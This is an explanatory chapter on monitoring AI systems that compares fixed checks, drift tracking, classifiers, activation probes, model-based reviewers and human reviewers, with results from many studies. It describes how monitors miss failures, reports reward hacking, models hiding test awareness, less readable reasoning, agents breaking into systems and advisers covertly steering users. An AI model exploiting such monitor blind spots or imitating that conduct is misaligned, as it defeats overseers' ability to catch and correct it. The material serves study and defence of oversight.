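Other medical monitors lack one or more of these. Blood oxygen changes too late, and the chest-movement monitor in Darwin could look normal with the tube in the gullet. Monitors of AI systems differ in the same ways. The main types are:

| Type | What goes in | What raises a flag | Delay | Typical miss |
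|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check | Test results, permissions, network logs | Breach of a written rule | Seconds, or as long as the tests take | A failure that no rule covers |
| Statistical tracking | Error rates, response times, features of the inputs | A value outside its usual range | Until enough cases accumulate | One serious failure among many normal cases |
| Trained classifier | The text of a request or answer | A score above a threshold | Usually under a second | Failures unlike its training examples |
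| Activation probe | Numbers from inside the model | A score above a threshold | Almost none | Honest mistakes |
| Model-based reviewer | Outputs, actions or written reasoning | Another language model's verdict | Seconds, or until the session ends | Errors that both models make |

### Fixed checks on results

A fixed check compares something observable with a rule written in advance. A test suite runs an agent's code on inputs with known answers. A permission check flags attempts to open folders outside the agent's task, and a network rule flags connections to addresses not on an approved list. These checks are fast, and the agent's confidence in its work does not affect them as long as the agent cannot edit the rules or the logs.

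Automated monitors can still measure the wrong thing. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 coding tasks. One model submitted work in every attempt, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. A monitor that counted submissions would have shown a perfect record. Jarmak adds that even a good test is useless if it was never run on the version under review. The Darwin team made a similar mistake when they read a trace from the wrong machine.

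Nobody can foresee every failure, so a developer might ask the AI to write its own checks. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested how well this works. AI agents wrote programs for five tasks: two arcade games (Seaquest and Kangaroo), a survival game (Craftax), adjusting the capacity of a simulated online service, and compiling a daily report from simulated apps (AppWorld). The agents revised each program until it scored well. In some program formats, they also had to list the program's assumptions and write a check for each one, which ran at every step.

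The researchers then froze the programs and changed the environment, for example by altering what an action did or how an app responded. Separate AI sessions that had never seen the programs wrote all but nine of the changes. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half of its original score, and a detector counted as missing the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs. The table shows the share of failures missed for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The outcome rule flags any run in which the program achieves less than half of its usual success. The range monitor flags any recorded quantity that falls outside the range seen in 20 normal runs.

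| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the outcome rule | Missed by the range monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Service capacity | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not possible | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The agents' own checks missed at least half of the failures in four of the five tasks. They also raised false alarms in 21% of normal Seaquest runs. The percentages are uncertain because the tests covered few programs and few kinds of change. For Seaquest, the 95% interval runs from 32 to 71%.

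A correct check can miss a total failure. In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and one program checked that touching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers changed the game so that divers swam away. The submarine then never touched a diver, so the check had nothing to test, and rescues fell from 3.6 per run to zero without an alarm.

Anaesthetists treat an absence of carbon dioxide as an alarm, but this program did not treat missing evidence as a problem. Cao and colleagues tried the anaesthetists' approach by also tracking how often each check was confirmed, so that they could flag any check that stopped applying. At a false-alarm rate of 3 to 4%, this cut the share of failures missed in Seaquest from 61% to 15%, though they had chosen the settings using the same data. With those settings fixed, the method missed 11 to 20% of failures in other sets of Codex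 programs and 48% in programs written by six other models.

Changing the instructions helped even more. The researchers told some agents that they would be called back to repair the program only if a check failed. Codex's miss rate then fell from 69% to 6% in new Seaquest programs and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Every Seaquest program written with this instruction checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, and none written without it did. Three open models, whose weights anyone can download, still missed 84 to 100% of their AppWorld failures with the same instruction.

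Cao and colleagues had predicted in writing that Codex would still miss at least 30% of failures in Seaquest and at least half in AppWorld. Both predictions were wrong. Of the 120 predictions they registered, 69 were right, 36 were wrong, 14 could not be settled, and one was right for four of five models. Publishing the wrong predictions makes the study more credible. The errors also suggest that specialists can't reliably predict which monitor will work, so developers need to test each monitor on known faults.

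### Error rates and drift

Statistical tracking compares a measurement with its own history. A simple control chart calculates

z = (x − m) ÷ s

where x is the latest value, m is the average over a comparison period, and s is the standard deviation, which describes how much the value ordinarily varies. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, flag most of their measures when z passes 2 in the harmful direction.

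Suppose an assistant's hourly error rate averages 2% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. An hour at 3% has a z of 2.5, which raises a flag if the threshold is 2. If ordinary variation follows a bell curve, z exceeds 2 by chance about 2.3% of the time, so an hourly check would raise a false flag about every two days. A threshold of 3 would reduce that to about one a month but would miss the hour at 3%.

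The choice of comparison group matters too. Boston and colleagues compared documents within a single run, usually about ten, and set a threshold of 3 standard deviations for measures such as timing. But in a group of ten, no value can lie more than 3 standard deviations from an average that includes it. This may be why the one efficiency check that used only this threshold never raised a flag. When they compared whole runs, they avoided the problem by leaving the run under test out of the average.

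The delay depends on how busy the system is. If 1% of conversations normally fail and the rate doubles, the increase takes about 400 conversations to reach two standard deviations. A single disaster may never show up, because one deleted database among 10,000 ordinary sessions hardly changes the average.

Some control charts add up small deviations or give recent values more weight to reveal a slow decline. Cao and colleagues tried one of each on progress in Seaquest. The first missed 67% of 295 failures and the second missed 46%. The simple outcome rule did much better in the same game, probably because it compared the total with the program's own record only at the end of each run.

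Developers can also watch for input drift, which occurs when the questions or data reaching a system differ from those it handled before. The range monitor in the table above does this. It caught most failures in three of the tasks, but in those tasks it also flagged 52 to 69% of the cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked. It was useless in Craftax, where it flagged 68% of days on which nothing had changed. Drift is weak on the third property of a good signal because many harmless events change it in the same way as a failure.

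Persistent noise can hide failures as well. Boston and colleagues tested their monitors on an unfinished AI system for auditors. They ran the system 220 times on synthetic company records. For each of 100 fictional companies, they ran it once on clean records and once on records with a single planted error, such as a wrong total or an implausible date. For another 20, they ran it only on clean records. The system had two known defects. It read every document as though it were an invoice, and the stage that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. Eight monitors, all fixed rules or statistics, checked the records of its processing.

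The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and an automatic rule sent the 243 rated "critical" to people. The researchers had expected variation in the measurements to distinguish records with a planted error from those without one, but the findings looked the same for both. They think the defects hid the errors because the defects affected every document alike, and that a defect affecting only some documents would hide less.

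The paper presents the drop from 10,453 findings to 243 as a 43-fold reduction in human work. However, 220 of the 243 came from a check that compared the number of documents listed with the number processed, and they were false because the test software had counted hidden Macintosh files as documents. Another 10,057 findings concerned documents misread as invoices, a real defect that needed repair. Because these findings were rated "marginal", the rule sent them to automated tracking, where no person would review them. Boston and colleagues correctly point out that the reduction would be 445-fold without the false count, but giving people fewer findings to review helps only if the important ones are still included.

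### Classifiers and probes

Developers build a classifier by training a model on examples of text labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The classifier scores new text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. It is usually fast enough to check an answer before the user sees it, but it is less reliable on kinds of failure that were missing from its training examples.

An experiment by Cao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much examples help, although it used monitors written by Codex, not trained classifiers. After Codex had seen up to three recordings of its program failing, its monitors missed 4% of failures caused by the changes in those recordings, compared with 18% without the recordings. The miss rate for failures caused by new changes fell less, from 28% to 19%.

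An activation probe is a classifier that uses the model's internal state instead of its text. As a language model works, it represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. To build a simple probe for cheating, a researcher records the activations during examples of cheating and of honest work, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The result, d, is a direction in the space of activations. For a new list of activations, a, the probe calculates

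score = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

and raises a flag if the score is high enough. This takes very little computing, so a probe can check everything the model does as it does it.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes such a probe for reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by a shortcut, such as copying the answer key. Goodfire sells tools for studying the inside of models, so it has an interest in the result. It found the signal using simple synthetic code examples. It reports that its probes also worked on material very different from their training data and caught some cases that language models missed when reading the written reasoning.

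In the same research, three leading open models hacked the reward in 50 to 96% of their attempts at standard tests. When cheating is this common, even a poor monitor can have a high positive predictive value. If 90% of attempts involve cheating, a monitor that flags every attempt is right 90% of the time. A company whose agents rarely cheat would need to know how often the probe flags honest work.

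A probe has an advantage over reading a model's reasoning because it does not depend on what the model writes. But a probe for cheating detects a state in which the model represents its actions as cheating, so it would presumably miss a chatbot that states a wrong refund rule because it learned the wrong rule. Similarly, an instrument that detected an anaesthetist's doubts would have shown nothing as Glenda Logsdail's oxygen level fell, because her consultant was sure that he was treating an allergic reaction.

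*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for turning a language model's activations into readable sentences. The researchers train one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. An accurate reconstruction suggests that the description carried the information in the activations. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked the findings with other methods.

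### Language models that review other models

A model-based reviewer judges material against a description of acceptable behaviour. The material may be the final answer, the actions an agent took, or the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before answering. The reviewer can flag a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, which makes it the closest automated substitute for a human reader.

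The delay depends on when the reviewer runs. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a reviewer based on GPT-5.4 Thinking that read an agent's actions and reasoning after each session ended and sent suspicious cases to people. An agent could finish a harmful action before the review began.

Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. But the reasoning comes from the model under review, so it may leave out or misstate what led to the answer. Goodfire cites two 2025 studies as evidence that written reasoning can be misleading. It also cites a reply from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which argues that such reasoning can still be highly informative.

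Written reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research that measured this indirectly, by testing how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how far it can control what the written reasoning contains. Stronger base models and some design changes improved problem-solving without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning, and so could training on text written by models. Pachocki concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor this way, but acknowledges that both measures are imperfect. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra already seemed to do less of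 its thinking in readable text.

Model-based review is also expensive. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) describe how METR used AI to investigate OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis and still wasn't sure the AI's account was accurate.

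A cheaper reviewer can raise too many false alarms. Cao and colleagues gave the language model GLM-5.2 hourly summaries from the simulated online service and asked it after each day whether the service had changed. In 57% of 46 failing deployments, it reported a change before one had happened, whereas the researchers had predicted at most 10%. They ran the model without extended reasoning, so a model that reasons at greater length might do better.

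### Do reviewers share the blind spots of the models they check?

The most serious objection to model-based reviewers is that they may make the same mistakes as the models they check. Language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, and the reviewer is sometimes another copy of the model under review. If a model gives a wrong answer because it learned something false, a reviewer that learned the same thing will probably accept the answer.

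Shared mistakes also make extra reviewers less useful. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and 20 of them come from a false belief that the reviewer shares. If the reviewer misses 90% of those and 10% of the other 80, it misses 18 plus 8, or 26 in total. A second copy of the reviewer might catch nearly all of the 8 but few of the 18. (These figures are invented.)

High agreement between reviewers does not show that they are right. Jarmak points out that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time. In another of her examples, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and give the same verdict on 90, but they would agree on about 82 if each passed 90% at random.

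The experiments by Cao and colleagues offer some indirect support for the objection. The diver program relied on the assumption that chasing a diver would lead to reaching one, and the agent that wrote the program included no check for this. When the researchers asked for a separate monitor after the program was finished, monitors written by a new Codex session missed 33% of the Seaquest failures, compared with 27% for monitors written by the original Codex author.

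Other results from the same study count against it. When Codex received unlabelled recordings of its Seaquest programs, it reported that the environment had changed in all 120 recordings of failing runs and in none of the 80 normal ones. It also judged that the program was failing in 94% of the failing runs. In three of the tasks, 169 failures had raised no alarm, and Codex repaired 161 of them when the researchers called it back without telling it what had changed. Codex could detect the problems, but its checks had not examined the right evidence.

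Monitors that the open model Kimi-K2.6 wrote for Codex's Seaquest programs missed 47% of failures, compared with 26% for monitors that Codex wrote. Kimi's lower skill evidently outweighed any gain in independence from using a different model. Kimi's monitors might still be useful alongside Codex's if they caught different failures. If the two sets of misses were independent, about 12% of failures would escape both. If Kimi's monitors also missed every failure that Codex's missed, the figure would stay at 26%.

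In these experiments, models wrote monitoring programs rather than judging answers directly, so the results do not show how often a reviewer and the model it checks get the same question wrong. They do suggest that the evidence a reviewer receives matters at least as much as which model it is. Test results, network logs or the company's actual refund policy give a reviewer independent evidence to compare with the answer. If it sees only the answer, it must rely on its own knowledge, which may contain the same error.

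### Combining monitors in layers

Because each type of monitor misses different failures, developers combine them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the system the company uses on its own agents. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The cheapest method runs first so that the slower and more expensive ones can concentrate on fewer cases.

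Layered monitoring can filter out real failures as well as false alarms. If three layers each catch 90% of the failures that reach them and pass on only what they flag, all three will flag 73% of failures. If each layer instead checked all the activity independently, all three would miss only 1 failure in 1,000, but people would receive every layer's false alarms.

OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal activity, and has testers try to defeat the monitors. The audits are especially important if they include activity that the lowest layer did not flag, because reviewing only flagged activity cannot reveal what a monitor missed.

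OpenAI also lists the risk of encouraging agents to evade the monitor. If developers train a model to avoid being flagged, it may learn to hide the flagged behaviour instead of stopping it. Capnography does not have this problem, because a breathing tube cannot learn to produce a false trace.

### Why poor advice has no flat trace

A flat trace is informative because a physical process connects it to the fact being detected. Some AI failures have similar signals, such as code failing a test or an agent opening a file that it has no permission to read.

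Poor advice usually can't be checked against an agreed right answer or a prompt result. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether to pay off a mortgage early or invest the money, and it recommends paying off the mortgage. Two competent financial advisers might disagree about that answer. The result will take years to appear and will depend on interest rates and the stock market as well as the advice, so no measurement available that day would reliably show that the advice was poor.

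Boston and colleagues make a similar point about auditing, where whether an AI system's work is correct is often a matter of professional judgement and human reviewers disagree about difficult cases. They add that average scores mostly reflect easy, common tasks, so a system with 87% average accuracy could still fail unpredictably on the riskiest cases.

Users' reactions are one possible substitute. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to look for subtle signs in conversations that an answer did not help the user, including signs of problems that the user has not noticed. This could reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to define. But some users are happy with bad advice that flatters them, and others are annoyed by good advice they did not want to hear. Users' reactions are independent of the chatbot's errors only if users have another way to know that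 the advice is poor.

A company can define some kinds of poor advice precisely. It might flag any recommended dose above a medicine's licensed maximum, or any investment answer that leaves out a required warning. The monitor then detects only those faults, which may be a small part of what makes advice poor. If a company instead defines poor advice as whatever its model-based reviewer rejects, the reviewer will have a sensitivity of 100% by definition, like the capnograph in some of the sedation studies.

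Comparing answers can help when a question has one right answer. In AppWorld, a program could not detect whether its report was correct, so Codex wrote checks that obtained the same information in two ways and flagged any difference. A monitor could similarly ask a chatbot about a refund rule in several wordings. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but matching answers could all contain the same mistake. Conflicting answers to the mortgage question would not prove a failure, because both could be reasonable.

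## How human reviewers and automated monitors compare in controlled tests on AI

Companies that run AI agents usually have people back up their automated monitors, expecting them to recognise failures that the software was not built to find. Researchers can test this by planting faults in an AI system's work and counting how many of the faults people find. Experiments that test people and an automated reviewer on the same faults are much rarer, so most of the comparison has to rely on studies that tested only one or the other.

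### What limits human reviewers

Attention fades quickly when little happens. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour they were missing more of them. Rare targets are also easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Serious AI failures are probably even rarer in ordinary use.

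Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that AI agents make the problem worse. When an agent keeps asking for permission, its user learns to click "approve" without reading, which they call approval fatigue. They also repeat the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that operators get less practice as an automated system takes over more of their work, so they are least prepared when it fails. This is a position paper that draws on research in other fields, much of it about older kinds of automation.

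In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced programmers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. The programmers said they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and those who did skimmed it. The programmers tended to notice trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

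This was partly sensible, because the developers gave their agents small jobs that finished quickly and then checked the result. But checking was difficult because the developers had not written the code, there was a lot of it, and they had to reread everything after each fix in case the agent had changed something else. Some took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, or passed tests as proof that the code was right. Others were strict, and one approved every line. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Agents now take on much longer jobs than they did in mid-2025, so real-time checking probably matters more now.

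Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of that coding agent let it proceed without approval more often than newer users, but also interrupted it more often. Experienced users may have learned when to check, so less checking does not necessarily mean worse checking. However, it is much easier to count interruptions than to tell whether they came at the right moments.

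Even skilled reviewers cannot catch failures in transcripts they never read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses company disclosures to estimate how much agent activity reaches a human safety reviewer. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and at most one in a million overall. OpenAI's figures imply a share between 0.001% and 0.01%.

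These numbers cover only dedicated safety review on the platforms that the companies described, and the employee who gave an agent its task may also notice that something is wrong. But the numbers mean that safety reviewers see almost nothing except what automated filters have selected, so a failure that the filters miss will reach them only by chance.

Well-written output can also make AI failures harder for people to detect. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or just the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. A randomised experiment from September 2026 shows that users may notice little when an AI misleads them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about everyday financial or emotional decisions.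 One adviser was neutral, and two had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. One of those two also used established persuasion techniques. The two misaligned advisers raised the odds that a person would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight times.

Most people still called them helpful. If we count a refusal to call the adviser helpful as a flag, the result can be read as a detection test:

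| Scenarios | Flagged the neutral adviser | Flagged the two misaligned advisers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Financial | 2.5% | 13.2% and 21.1% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 13.5% and 24.4% |

In the emotional scenarios, one of the misaligned advisers drew barely more complaints than the neutral one. A trained reviewer should do better, because nobody had asked these participants to look for bad advice and "helpful" is a vague word. But a company that relies on user complaints to reveal poor advice depends on people in the same position.

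### Programmers looking for planted faults

A seeded-fault test plants known faults in a stream of work and counts how many the reviewers catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran one on 36 people who could program in Python. Each person used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct for two of them. For two others, it contained a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. For the remaining two, it contained a silent fault, which broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case but passed every check. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read, test and edit the code, question the agent, and decide when to submit the work.

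Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. Faults they noticed but failed to repair counted as misses, so the detection rate may be a little higher. They fixed 75% of the silent faults in one task and 8% in another, so an overall rate from a test like this depends as much on the researchers' choice of faults as on the reviewers.

Programmers with more expertise fixed more of the silent faults. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that the useful skill was programming.

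Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the fault. After 34 of the 43 missed faults, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and the ratings after successful repairs were only slightly higher. They were better at judging how hard they had looked. They rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they found the fault, and they spent longer on those tasks (10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A company deciding which reviews to trust would learn more by asking reviewers how carefully they checked than how sure they are.

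Seeing the agent fail made participants more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks were also not equally hard, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. Participants saw their results halfway through, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though practice with the tasks could also explain that rise.

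The researchers hoped that eye movements, heart rate or typing would reveal when a person had stopped paying attention. Eye movements and heart rate did not. The clearest sign of attention was a lack of typing. People who fixed the fault spent 62% of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% for people who missed it. A company that measured its reviewers by clicks and comments per hour would reward the wrong behaviour.

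Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found a similar pattern in longer work. They watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company sets for job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid answers. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less as a result.

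### When the agent influences the expert

A reviewer may also miss a problem because the agent has persuaded them that there isn't one. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper that Anthropic's piece summarises.

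Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, spent about an hour analysing data from an invented farming cooperative. They had to estimate whether an advice service for farms had raised productivity, and recommend expanding or closing it. The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour, but the participants did not know this. The agent argued honestly for its option and had instructions to give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

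The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), none of research experience, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. When the specialists explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Because both options were defensible, the 86% is not an error rate, and a specialist with no strong view lost nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and chance could explain it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection that registration gives, though hardly enough to explain an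 effect of 72 points.

The trial is relevant to failure detection because it concerns the reviewer's independence. Glenda Logsdail's colleagues accepted her consultant's diagnosis before they had examined the evidence, and a specialist who works through a problem with an agent may accept the agent's conclusion in the same way. They would then be poorly placed to review the result, and their written reasons would not show that they had accepted the conclusion too early. A second reviewer who had not seen the agent's arguments would provide a better check.

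The agent also seems to have greatly improved the specialists' work. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to work without the agent, so some of the gap may reflect differences between those who chose to use it and those who did not. Even so, the agent could plausibly have removed many ordinary mistakes while also making most of the judgement calls.

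### Comparisons on the same work

The most direct comparison comes from code review. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model to write criticisms of code that ChatGPT had produced. They planted bugs in some of the code, so they knew the right answer, and paid contractors to review the same code. The model caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, human judges preferred the model's criticisms to the contractors' in 63% of cases. However, the model reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and paid contractors are not necessarily the best available experts.

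*Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (2025) compared human reviewers of industrial C# code with language models adapted to the task and with SonarQube, a widely used program that checks code against fixed rules. The human reviewers consistently did better, mainly because their comments took more account of the surrounding project. Using that context is a different skill from spotting a planted bug. For example, a reviewer who knows why a company built its billing system in a certain way can object to a change that would pass every test. The models were also much weaker than those available now, so the result is better evidence for the value of context than for a lasting human lead.

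Cihan (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, asked two older models to judge whether 492 pieces of AI-written code were correct, with no human comparison. Given a description of the problem, GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 39% of silent faults that Dissanayake's programmers fixed, so they don't show that even old models beat people. Cihan's percentages count correct verdicts on good and bad code together, while the 39% covers only bad code, and Dissanayake and colleagues chose faults that would slip past automatic checks.

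Many studies use experts as the answer key, which decides the contest in advance. *ProjDevBench* (2026) is a test of how well coding agents build whole software projects, and it uses a language model to judge whether each project breaks an explicit requirement. Several people judged the same projects, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The model agreed with it 85.2% of the time. Its kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by luck, was 0.71. Kappa is

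κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

so a kappa of 0.71 implies that chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement. The model clearly did much better than guess. But when it disagreed with the experts the scoring counted it as wrong, even if it had found a violation that they had overlooked. An automated reviewer can at best draw with the experts in such a study.

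HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, has the same limit. A language model graded answers against criteria written by physicians, and its grades matched those of individual physicians about as closely as the physicians' grades matched one another. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a physician as a grader, but this result does not show whether either would detect a dangerous answer that the criteria did not cover.

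Good agreement in a test can also give a false impression of how a reviewer will perform in practice, where violations are usually much rarer. If 1% of cases were violations, about 5% of the cases flagged by a reviewer with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity would be actual violations. The same calculation applies to human reviewers, and people also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

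The studies differ in who reviewed the work and in how the researchers decided what was correct:

| Study | Reviewers | What decided the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Trained model and paid contractors | Planted bugs | Model caught more, with more false reports |
| *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* | Adapted models, SonarQube and people | Quality of the comments | People did better |
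| Cihan | Two general models | Whether the code was correct | 64 to 69% of verdicts right |
| *ProjDevBench* | A language model | Experts' majority verdict | 85% agreement |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Planted faults | 39% of silent faults fixed |

Records of agents at work are the hardest material to test with, because testers have to know what happened before they can score a reviewer. That can be hard to establish, as METR found with the OpenAI agents' transcripts. Planting a fault in a genuine record avoids this difficulty, at least for the planted fault.

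### Why consistent rules often match experts

Researchers were comparing expert judgement with fixed rules long before AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which a trained person and a simple formula predicted the same outcome, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would do well at college. The person did better in hardly any of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

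Consistency explains much of this. A formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, while a person's answer varies with tiredness, mood and the previous case. Suppose an expert applies a good rule in their head but adds random variation to it. Then

expert's accuracy = rule's accuracy × √(consistency)

where accuracy is the correlation between prediction and outcome, and consistency is the share of the variation in the expert's answers that comes from the rule. If the rule has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and the expert's consistency is 0.64, the expert's correlation is 0.4. The formula wins without knowing anything that the expert doesn't know.

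More information does not always help experts either. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse in studies where they had interview material. A vivid impression from a conversation can lead an expert to neglect duller but more predictive facts. Reviewers who read an agent's articulate explanation of its own work may make the same mistake.

Meehl also described a limit to the advantage of rules. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a certain man goes to the cinema every week, but this week he has broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, which can't account for the injury because broken legs were too rare to be among the facts it was built on. Many AI failures likewise involve something that an automated check wasn't built to consider. When the divers in the game Seaquest began to swim away, the program's own check had nothing to test,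 but a person watching the screen could have seen that no diver was ever rescued.

A formula also needs past cases with known outcomes, which a company has for failed payments or crashed sessions but often lacks for poor advice. A language model that reviews transcripts is not a formula in Meehl's sense, because it can give different verdicts on the same transcript and persuasive writing may influence it as it influences people. The old research therefore supports fixed checks and statistical tracking of familiar failures more strongly than it supports model-based reviewers. It also supports giving human reviewers a short list of questions to answer about every case, instead of asking for their overall impression.

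### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was concentrated in tasks that required a decision, such as judging whether an image was fake. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better to begin with, but adding a person tended to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments used systems from before mid-2023, most of them far weaker than current ones.

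A small calculation shows why a competent person can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI reviewer is right about 90% of cases and a person about 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 26% of cases:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI right | 72% | 18% |
| AI wrong | 8% | 2% |

The person has the final say. If they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair is right in 85% of cases (72% plus 13%), less often than the AI alone. To improve on the AI, the person has to settle at least 70% of disagreements correctly. People normally rely on confidence to settle them, but Dissanayake's participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

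Unlike the teams in most of those experiments, a team detecting failures does not have to agree on one verdict, so it can investigate anything that either a person or the monitor flags. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures, and people who read everything catch 39% of those it misses, the same rate as Dissanayake's programmers. Together they catch about 88% of failures. Suppose instead that people see only what the monitor flags, and that nobody acts until a person confirms the flag. If people recognised 39% of the real failures among the flags, the team would act on only 31% of all failures, compared with the 80% the monitor caught. The true loss should be smaller, because in practice a flag shows people where to look, and Dissanayake's participants readily identified faults when the failure was visible.

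McAleese and colleagues tested such a combination. The model's criticisms helped contractors find more bugs, and the contractors caught about as many as the model did alone while reporting fewer imaginary ones. This is better than the average result in Vaccaro's review, perhaps because checking whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it.

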